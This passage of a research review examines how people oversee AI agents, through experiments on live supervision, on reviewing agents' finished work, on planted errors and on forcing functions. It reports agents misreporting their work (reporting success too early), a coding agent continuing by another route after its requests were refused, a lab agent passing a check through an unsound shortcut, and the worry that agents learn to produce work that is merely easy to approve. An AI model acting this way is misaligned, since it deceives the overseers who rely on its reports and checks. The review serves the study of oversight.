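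*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, however, that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a command. "Delete the old branches" would look sensible in a plan, but the overseer couldn't tell from it that the agent was going to delete the copies on the server. Approving the plan therefore can't replace checking the command that carries it out.

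### Preventing bad actions and correcting them

An overseer can reduce harm by preventing the agent from attempting a bad action or by noticing the attempt and stopping it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these separately in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. Computer-use agents operate websites and programs by clicking and typing. Forty-eight people supervised them on live websites, using four oversight strategies that differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person was involved.

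The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at intervening once such an action was visible.

A simple formula shows why both numbers matter. If an agent does something problematic in a share *e* of tasks, and the overseer corrects a share *c* of these problems, the share of tasks left with an uncorrected problem is

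*e*(1 − *c*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent causes a problem in 40 of 100 tasks and the overseer corrects a quarter of them, leaving 30. If planning halves the number of problems to 20 and she still corrects a quarter, 15 remain. Without the plan, she would have to correct 25 of the 40 to get the same result. Counting only the remaining problems in an experiment would therefore make it look as if the plan had made people better at catching mistakes, when it had only reduced the number of mistakes.

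The result on correction is less certain than the one on prevention, because people who meet few problems have few chances to show whether they can correct them. In the interviews, people had to recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement before they stepped in, and having a stop button was not enough. This fits Anthropic's study, in which every tester had a button to reject the command and most didn't use it.

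Rejecting an action may not correct the problem either. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent during a debugging session. The agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach was consistent with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should let the user choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, someone who doesn't want an agent to read her password file may also want to stop it from getting the password elsewhere.

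### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

An earlier experiment, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), shows what people look at while an agent works. (This Tang is not the author of the Duplo thesis.) The experiment used 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight by watching a recording of its work. They could pause the video, let it run to signal approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

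Across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72 percent of the time on their own and 85 percent when supervising Operator. The paper says that supervision made people less likely to be manipulated in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in ten. In four tasks, everyone avoided the manipulation either way, and in two tasks, people did worse with the agent.

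The result may be largely due to Operator itself. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation in 11 of the tasks, so a supervisor on those tasks mostly had to let it continue. In the other five it stopped to ask the user, so those tasks test human judgement better.

| Manipulative design | Avoided it alone | Avoided it when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
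| A confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |

On average, people avoided 54 percent of these five manipulations when supervising and 33 percent when working alone. Only about 11 people did each task under each condition, so one or two of them could account for the worse result with registration. The improvement on the first two designs is larger. It is also plausible, because an agent that stops and asks draws attention to a box that people tend to overlook. Participants almost always looked at the agent's action when it asked for confirmation.

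At other times they mostly accepted what the agent did until something unexpected happened, such as the agent skipping the terms and conditions. Then they often ended the task, which the study counted as avoiding the manipulation even if they hadn't noticed it. Tang, Chen and colleagues don't report how often people ended a task for no good reason, so people may have achieved part of the improvement by leaving work unfinished.

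Supervisors' attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen. Four people said they looked only at the product the agent selected and overlooked manipulative claims about the other products. Two inspected only the tab it had opened. One accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags and realised they might be too small only after returning to the website. The researchers call this attentional tunnelling, the same effect Tang suspected in people who built with an overlay.

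The evidence for it comes mostly from what people said afterwards. In the questionnaires, supervisors reported noticing no manipulation in 66 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone. The difference is small, and it could also mean that there was less to notice once the agent had gone past the manipulative part of the page.

The screen layout also made supervision harder. The agent's plan appeared as text on one side and its actions on the other, and eight people said they switched back and forth and often missed an action. Thirteen had to guess the agent's reasons for a choice, for instance that it had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Highlighting the choice on the web page could reduce the switching, as an overlay on a workbench does. But if the highlight marked only the product the agent had picked, people would have even less reason to look at the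 others.

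## Finding errors in work an agent has finished

Someone who reviews an agent's work after it has finished can look at the steps in any order, take as long as she likes and, if the work is software, run tests. She also doesn't have to answer prompts while the agent runs. Developers who use coding agents already rely more on this kind of review than on live monitoring, though many take shortcuts. The main difficulty is that finished work usually looks right even when it contains errors. Two experiments from 2026 measured how well people find these errors, one in answers to factual questions and the other in code.

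### Small errors in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser while the user follows its work. The agent's trace contains its plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

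In the first study, people gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants working with the agent got this wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find the price for children and estimated it. This happened to six people, and only three of them noticed. Nine of the 12 participants complained that the agent's trace was wordy, repetitive or hard to understand.

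Reading the trace more carefully wouldn't always have helped. One person added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order and read in the trace that three items were now in the cart, but the cart contained only two. A trace is partly the agent's own account of its work, so it can contain the same mistakes as the work.

### Flowcharts, citations and requirements

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand:

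- a flowchart of the agent's main actions, with screenshots behind the boxes;
- a citation display, which explained the answer in a short text and linked underlined phrases to screenshots;
- a specification, which listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick next to those the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made (for example, that a family buying a museum membership wouldn't bring guests).

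Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three finished answers with each display. Two of the three answers were wrong.

| Display | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 |

Each display had its own questions, so the differences between displays may be due to how hard the questions were. For some questions, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement. People took longest with the specification, partly because they went back to the full trace more often to find out what the agent had done.

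People who approved wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One approved a wrong answer because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". An outline of the process usually doesn't reveal that a step was done badly. For example, a box in a flowchart can show that the agent looked up some reviews, but not that it misread them. An outline can reveal a missing step, and one person did notice that the agent had never checked, as the question required, whether a reviewer had children.

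### Highlighted evidence and green check marks

The final interface combined the specification with the full trace and highlighted the relevant evidence on the screenshots and in the text, much as an overlay marks a part on a workbench. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reviewer to the evidence for it. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

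Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used the ordinary trace for four answers and the new interface for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves. The table gives the results, including the numbers of wrong answers caught and correct answers rejected, which are calculated from the averages in the paper.

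| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgements (of 48) | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Seconds taken when catching a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when approving a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when approving a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

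People caught 54 percent of the errors with either interface, but those who caught an error did so 15 percent faster with the new one. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

The change in confidence could make wrong approvals harder to catch. With the ordinary trace, people who approved a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident than people who approved a correct one, so a company could have sent every hesitant approval to a second reviewer. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in wrong and correct approvals.

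### Check marks that repeat the agent's claims

The green check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers placed them by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a check mark. An automatic version would have the same weakness if it had no other source of information.

The check mark in Kyaw and colleagues' assembly headset looks similar but is based on better evidence, because the headset compares the worker's actions with a standard that someone else set. The check marks in the review interface are more like ones the worker could give herself.

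Grunde-McLaughlin's team suspects that the marks raised people's confidence, but the team didn't test a version without the marks, so the highlights or the neat list of requirements may have had the same effect. One participant approved an answer because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense.

Highlights also can't show what is missing from an answer. For one question, the agent had to identify which of Apple's directors had not held top executive posts at their companies when they joined the board. It named only one of the three. Highlighted evidence can support that name, but it can't reveal the other two. Several participants worried about this kind of gap, because they could check the facts in front of them but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

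Agents misreport their own work fairly often. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used an AI model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6 percent of the 16,118 cases it found, the agent had given a wrong account of its work, for example by reporting success too early. This share grew over time, although objections became rarer. The study covers only problems that developers complained about in the chat, so it can't show how many false reports they believed.

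### How much 12 people can show

The experiment had only 12 participants, so its estimates are imprecise. The estimated effect on accuracy is a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 0.52 to a gain of 0.94. The interface could have made people moderately worse at judging answers or much better. The interval for the time saved in catching errors also includes zero.

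Only the rise in confidence among people who missed an error is distinguishable from zero, and barely so (0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88). It comes from comparing 11 judgements with 11 others. The calculation treats these judgements as independent, although the same people made several of them.

A second experiment found much the same pattern, which makes the finding more credible. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the same filters and search terms, marking the evidence in red. In one example, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit had searched in Highland Park instead. The reviewer could see the wrong location on the page and correct it there.

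Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary list of links for another four. When they reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without it. Their confidence was 6.05 on a seven-point scale with HANSEL and 4.82 without it. They gave the right final answer in 82.1 percent of tasks with HANSEL and 75.0 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). When the agent's answer was wrong, they still gave the right one in 67.9 percent of tasks with HANSEL and 60.7 percent without it.

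Both experiments suggest that marking the evidence saves time and makes people more confident. Neither rules out a modest improvement in accuracy, which a larger study might find. But designers shouldn't treat higher confidence as a sign of better review. *DiLLS* (2026), for example, reports that summaries of agents' behaviour at several levels of detail raised developers' average confidence in the failures they had identified from 3.42 to 4.50. That increase alone isn't evidence that they identified more failures or the right ones.

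### A graph that showed missing steps

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, found a clear improvement in people's judgements. Their program, Trace2Flow, turns the record of a finished run into a graph. Each box is an operation, such as reading a file, and the lines show where its output went. Clicking a box shows its input and output data.

Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished office tasks. In some reviews they had only the chat window and the agent's output, and in others they also had the graph. They judged 7 of 23 cases correctly without the graph and 15 of 23 with it. The benefit depended on the type of error.

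| Error in the finished task | Right without the graph | Right with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sent two groups of news articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Never saved the separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Added customer reviews that were already in the spreadsheet | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

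The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. For example, the missing list of books appeared as a missing branch. The graph helped less with the CV, where the agent took the right step but misjudged a fact. This may also explain why the flowchart did so badly in the Magentic-UI study. The questions there required the agent to look up and compare facts, so a sensible sequence of steps could easily end in a wrong answer.

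The participants also had a description of the task's goal. The errors with the articles and the books occurred because the agent had followed badly written requests, so someone who compared the graph only with the request would have found no mismatch.

Accuracy also varied with how people used the graph. Those who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the request, judged 17 of 23 cases correctly. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10, and the two who looked only at the graph were both wrong. People who already suspected an error may have been more likely to compare sources, so comparing sources may not explain the whole difference.

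The study's main weakness is that every case contained an error, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The graph may have made people better at recognising errors or just more suspicious, and we can't tell which because the experiment didn't measure false alarms.

### Code that passes its checks

A reviewer of software can run the program, which gives her evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python, a common programming language, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote one function per task, and the participants could read it, edit it, run it with their own examples or question the agent. Before handing in the code, they had to run a set of automatic checks, and the code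 had to pass. The researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functions.

Each participant did two tasks in each of three conditions:

- the agent's code was correct and passed the checks;
- the code had a silent defect, so it was wrong but passed the checks;
- the code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

The order of the conditions varied between participants. Each participant did three tasks, saw how their solutions had turned out, and then did three more with the conditions in the same order.

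People found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent (one of the 72 outcomes is missing). They noticed a few more but didn't manage to fix them. The paper gives no figure for false alarms, such as how often people "corrected" code that was already right.

### A refund that the code ignored

One task was to add up what each member of a club owed. The function had to count approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The silent defect was that it ignored refunds too. Suppose a reviewer tries three examples:

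| Example | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| $40 charge and a cancelled $25 charge | $40 | $40 |
| $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

The first example tests very little. The second is a sensible test of a real requirement, but the defect doesn't affect its result. Only the third exposes the defect, and the reviewer still has to realise that the total should be zero. She could also find the defect by reading the code, if she noticed that it treats refunds and cancellations alike.

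Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got toward finding each of the 71 silent defects. In 6 cases, people ran only the required checks. In 23, they also did something nonspecific, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its code. In 40, they tested a particular requirement. Five of these tests were of the wrong requirement, as with the cancelled charge above, and the other 35 could have revealed the defect.

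People didn't always fix a defect after producing evidence of it. In 5 of those 35 cases, they had the revealing result in front of them but didn't recognise it as a problem. In another 4, they saw the problem but failed to fix it. They fixed the defect in the other 26, and fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

Most of the failures therefore happened before anyone had produced useful evidence. Nearly everyone checked something, so a company that recorded only whether reviewers had run tests would have noticed few problems. One participant assumed the solution was correct because the tests and required checks had passed. These passes were genuine, unlike the check marks in the Magentic-UI study, but the tests and checks covered too little.

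Nine of 12 people fixed the billing task, which was the easiest. Only 1 of 12 fixed a function that was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room but also merged back-to-back ones, because the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The 39 percent figure therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and it isn't an estimate of how many real defects reviewers catch.

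### Confidence, thoroughness and time

Participants who missed a silent defect were usually sure of their work. In 34 of the 43 misses (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, participants' confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Seeing their results after that round lowered their confidence in later tasks only slightly.

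Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide, averaging 4.14 when they fixed a defect and 3.49 when they missed one. The ratings were useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, since people who generally rated themselves highly didn't check more than others. A tool that used these ratings would have to compare each one with that reviewer's usual rating.

People spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the defect rather than looking for it. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Smart glasses recorded their eye movements and a watch recorded their heart rate, but neither measure reliably showed whether someone was about to miss a defect.

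*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) left repair out of the comparison. In this study, 86 programmers only had to judge whether AI-written assertions about short functions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. Programmers who recognised an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. Detection therefore seems to take longer, but by much less than five minutes in ten.

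The programmers recognised 49 percent of the incorrect assertions and rejected 26 percent of the correct ones. That gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.6, even lower than that of the people in Rosen's experiment who had no picture of the robot's path. The programmers were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

Explanations in plain English didn't improve people's judgements. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion checked, people were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent without any explanation. That drop may be due to chance, but their confidence was significantly higher (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). As with the highlighted evidence for web answers, the explanations made people feel they understood the work better than they did.

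### After a visible failure

People readily dealt with failed checks, which showed them that something was wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a failure would make people more careful with the next task. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure briefly makes people more alert and that one success is enough to undo the effect.

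This is plausible but far from certain. Only six people had a correct task in between, and each did the sequence twice, so a few careless participants could explain the result. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. The counts total 13 of 35, but the paper reports that people fixed 40 percent of the silent defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14.

People fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the failure's effect had merely worn off, their success rate should have returned to about that level instead of falling to 9 percent. Either the correct task made them more trusting than they had been at the start, or the six people were unusual. Differences in task difficulty don't seem to explain the drop, because it remained after the researchers adjusted for them.

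The difference between the two rounds was larger. People fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. They checked about as often in the second round, but more of their checks tested a specific requirement, and they were better at recognising a wrong result. By then they had seen their earlier mistakes, and one participant reported expecting a trap as a result. They had also had practice with the tasks, and the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from that of feedback. Developers rarely get such prompt feedback on defects they have missed.

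### Programming skill and experience with agents

More skilled programmers found more of the silent defects. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent, and advanced programmers 57 percent. The beginners weren't correspondingly less confident. One participant understood what the code was supposed to produce but not all of how it worked, and accepted it after running the tests. People who use an agent to write code they couldn't have written themselves may also be unable to judge it.

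The evidence for this link is modest. Only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, and the correlation just reached significance (0.34, p = 0.041). Kaufman and colleagues tested more than twice as many people and found no evidence that experience or skill in Python predicted how well people judged assertions. But their programmers judged one line of logic at a time. Dissanayake's participants had to choose a requirement and invent an example to test it, which may depend more on programming skill.

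People who often handed long tasks to AI agents were no more thorough and fixed no more defects than people who seldom did. Perhaps people learn little about silent defects from using agents because the work appears finished and they get no feedback on what they missed.

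## Planted errors, questions and pauses: can an interface make people check?

People who missed faults in an agent's finished work were usually confident, so telling reviewers to check when they feel unsure won't help much. Some designers have therefore tried putting reminders in the display, both in headsets and on screens that show AI advice.

### Questions below the instructions

In *From Following to Understanding*, Zhang, Yan and Suzuki (2025) added questions to AR instructions. They first had nine people try eleven kinds of prompt while making coffee and building an electronic circuit. Seven found the prompts to pause and reflect disruptive, and one called them "a bit bossy". People preferred short questions about the current step, such as whether it was necessary or how it would affect the result.

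In the main experiment, 16 novices wore an Apple Vision Pro headset and did both tasks, one with questions and one without. The questions were optional and appeared in small yellow type below the instructions for 12 of the 21 steps. People could also click on parts of an instruction for more detail.

In a quiz afterwards, people scored 0.66 standard deviations higher on the task that had included questions (p < 0.05). They also clicked for more detail more often during that task. The only measure of errors was whether the task succeeded. Eleven of 16 attempts succeeded without questions and apparently 15 of 16 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers didn't measure time, because participants were thinking aloud as they worked.

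People who built the circuit with questions rated their understanding at 3 out of 5, and those who built it without questions rated theirs at 4. If the difference is real, questions might reduce overconfidence, whereas highlighted evidence seems to increase it. But the paper's statistical test treats two separate groups of eight people as if they were pairs. A test for separate groups gives a p-value of about 0.10.

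The instructions in this experiment were always correct, and people trusted them almost completely. One participant said, "I never doubted it before I failed the task." The questions helped people understand what they were doing, but the experiment can't show whether people would have caught a wrong instruction.

### Deliberate errors in factories and airports

Wuttke suggested planting deliberate errors in a worker's instructions, which is more drastic than asking questions. The idea was untested at the time, and according to TUM, his team planned to investigate how it could work in real production.

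A worker who misses a planted error will build the product wrongly, so the system would have to detect the mistake and correct her before the next step. A headset that tracks parts could do this, but it could also catch her ordinary mistakes, so planted errors would be useful only for keeping her attentive.

Planting errors is easier in airport security, because the planted object exists only in a picture. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and gives the screener feedback. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback and become less inclined to report anything. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these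 fictional threats to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88 percent of the fictional threats, but some of those threats may have been easy to recognise as fakes. Based on 51 screeners' ratings of 600 of the images, an estimated 34 percent of the airport's fictional threats looked wrongly placed or implausible. For example, an object might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. Such flaws affected 8 percent of the threats inserted into bags, but more than half of those inserted among loose items in a tray.

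Screeners could therefore learn to look for badly inserted images instead of weapons, and their catch rate would overstate how well they detect real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, since most of the images looked realistic. However, their study measured realism and didn't test whether the fictional images help screeners find more real threats.

A catch rate also means little without the number of false alarms. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that the screener's decision determines whether colleagues must search the bag, typically by hand and with a test for traces of explosives. If fictional threats work by making screeners readier to report something, they will also cause more unnecessary searches. For example, a screener with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2 who flags 2 percent of harmless bags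 will catch 48 percent of threats. If she flags 10 percent, she will catch 76 percent, although she is no better at telling threats from harmless objects.

### Fabricated alerts in an English exam

Duolingo planted errors in the output of an AI system and published the experiment in 2025 as *When Machines Mislead*. Lee (2026) describes it in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*. People take Duolingo's English exam at home, and software flags typing patterns that suggest they are copying a text instead of composing one. Human proctors then review the recording and decide whether to uphold the alert.

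The researchers took old recordings of honest test takers, attached false alerts to particular moments and gave the recordings to proctors as ordinary work. The proctors upheld half of the false alerts. The company's usual accuracy checks had not revealed this problem, because the proctors had consistently scored above 90 percent on them.

The company then rewrote its guidelines to tell proctors that an alert was only preliminary and that they had to find independent evidence in the video before upholding it. The software and the screen stayed the same. The estimated share of false alerts that proctors rejected rose from 50 to 71 percent. The share of genuine alerts they rejected also rose, from 9 to 13 percent.

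These figures correspond to a rise in sensitivity from about 1.3 to 1.7, so proctors seem to have become better at telling the two kinds of alert apart, not just more sceptical. However, the company compared two successive studies rather than assigning proctors to the guidelines at random, so something else may have changed between the two.

The new guidelines prevented 21 mistakes per 100 false alerts and added 4 per 100 genuine ones. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the change is worthwhile only when more than about 16 percent of alerts are false. A university might accept more mistakes on genuine alerts to avoid accusing honest applicants. False alerts in real use may also be harder to reject than the planted ones, because something unusual in the typing must have triggered them, whereas the software had found nothing suspicious in the recordings used for the experiment.

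### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision so that a person has to think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people.

Participants saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system gave advice, and it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its advice and explanation at once. Others first had to either make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

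| Picking the right ingredient | Advice at once | Forcing function | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 64% | 48% | not applicable |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance, but people who used them still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI advice. The three versions did not differ significantly. People also rated the system as more complex with a forcing function (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5).

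Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the forcing functions also led people to reject some good advice. The averages imply that when the advice was correct, people were right about 72 percent of the time if they saw it immediately and about 67 percent of the time if they had to get past a forcing function. If those rates held for other systems, forcing functions would reduce overall accuracy when the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. They could still be worth using if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

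The benefit doesn't appear everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. It also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task oneself. That suggests making checking easier instead of making acceptance harder.

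### Questions about an AI system's plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the oversight of agents. It gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI system had prepared a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants said whether the work was ready and wrote feedback on it. The researchers then checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted errors.

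One group answered a question about what the AI had assumed in a step of the plan. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked to proceed.

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who considered a failed step (p = 0.008), and according to the abstract, that question reduced overreliance most effectively. But neither group differed significantly from the people who got no question, which is the comparison a designer needs. Answering both questions didn't make people significantly more accurate either, although they found the combination more helpful than either question alone.

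A further analysis in the paper makes the result harder to interpret. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the question about assumptions roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question. Adjusted accuracy was also higher on tasks with planted errors, whereas the unadjusted figures show it was lower. Both contradictions would disappear if right and wrong answers had been accidentally swapped in the analysis, in which case the question would have helped. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility, so it is unclear whether the question helped or did harm.

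The experiment also used fixed plans and drafts, not an agent at work that might depart from its plan.

### Proposals for overseeing agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose using many such measures together. (This is Avijit Ghosh, not the Ahana Ghosh of the writing experiment.) Following Bainbridge, they argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills and attention that oversight requires. They also worry about a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired reviewers may teach agents to produce work that is easy to approve.

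Theirs is a position paper with no experiments of its own. The table sets some of their proposals beside the closest available test.

| Proposal | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Record your own view before seeing the agent's | Buçinca and colleagues: less overreliance on wrong advice about meals |
| Answer questions at high-stakes moments | Ghosh and colleagues: no clear gain over no question |
| Verify consequential actions before they run | Anthropic: testers rejected 13.6 percent of dangerous commands |
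| Let software check what needs no judgement | Anthropic: the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands |
| Plant known errors in the agent's work | Duolingo: proctors upheld half of the false alerts |
| Train people to recognise their own lapses | Skitka: students followed 43 percent of wrong instructions instead of 64 |
| Track whether reviewers seek more evidence when stakes rise | New proposal, no test |
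| Track whether the agent's style changes as reviewers tire | New proposal, no test |

Only the two tests at Anthropic involved an agent's actions, and the classifier's result isn't evidence about human attention. The Duolingo result shows that planted errors can reveal poor checking, but it doesn't show that they improve checking.

Most of the remaining proposals concern how companies organise the work. They include regular practice without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and choosing overseers who don't benefit from approving the work. Most of them come from earlier research on attention and automation. They would not depend on a reviewer noticing that her attention has slipped.

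### What planted errors cost

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is weak evidence that a reviewer needs any of these, since even good reviewers miss some errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 percent. If one item in 50 contains a planted error, she has to review 1,000 items to produce this rough estimate. That is feasible for permission prompts but not for finished programs that take ten minutes each to check.

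Rare planted errors may not keep people alert either. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people became more alert after a visible failure, but one correct task seemed to be enough to undo this. Frequent planted errors would take more of reviewers' time and might lead them to reject more good work. The errors would also have to vary, or reviewers would learn to recognise them, as airport screeners do.

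Planted errors must also be harmless if the reviewer misses them, as Anthropic's altered permission prompts were. A bug planted in a program is riskier, because someone has to remove it before anyone uses the program.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to get past a forced question by typing meaningless text into the required box, even if the box improved the average result in an experiment. It therefore argues against slowing down every approval equally. The writing experiment lasted only an hour, which is too short to show whether people would still answer such questions seriously after a month.

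Monitoring whether reviewers still check has a similar weakness. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. A reviewer who knows her company tracks her time on each item can leave the page open while she does something else.

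## Which headset findings carry over to agent oversight

A display can highlight the right bolt for a worker or the right line in an agent's record for a reviewer, but no study appears to have tested directly whether a technique that helps in one job also helps in the other. The closest work combines smart glasses with AI agents but does not test this. *VisionClaw* (2026) presents smart glasses as an always-on way to use AI agents, and *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) surveys glasses whose software carries out tasks for the wearer. For now, any claim about transfer is an inference from how similar the two jobs are.

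### Seven differences between the jobs

| | Worker with a headset | Overseer of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The worker | The agent |
| Who has the correct answer | An engineer, before the work starts | Often nobody, at least not in full |
| How often errors occur | In about 1 to 16 steps out of 100 without an overlay | Usually unknown, though dangerous actions are probably rare |
| Pace and amount to check | One step at a time, at the worker's own speed | Dozens of requests during a run, or a long record after it |
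| Evidence | The parts on the bench | Files and test results, mixed with the agent's own account |
| Undoing a mistake | Usually possible until the product leaves the factory | Easy for an edited file, impossible for a leaked secret |
| Systems per person | One device and one job | One agent or many |

The biggest difference is who decides how to do the work. Passi and Singh (July 2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They argue that people delegate discretion as well as action to an agent, because the agent chooses how to reach the goal. A worker in a headset has little discretion, because an engineer has already chosen the steps.

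One of the laboratory's tasks was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the laboratory's tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. In most assembly work, a part in the right place is right however the worker got it there, but the agent's method mattered here because the same shortcut could give a wrong number with other flies.

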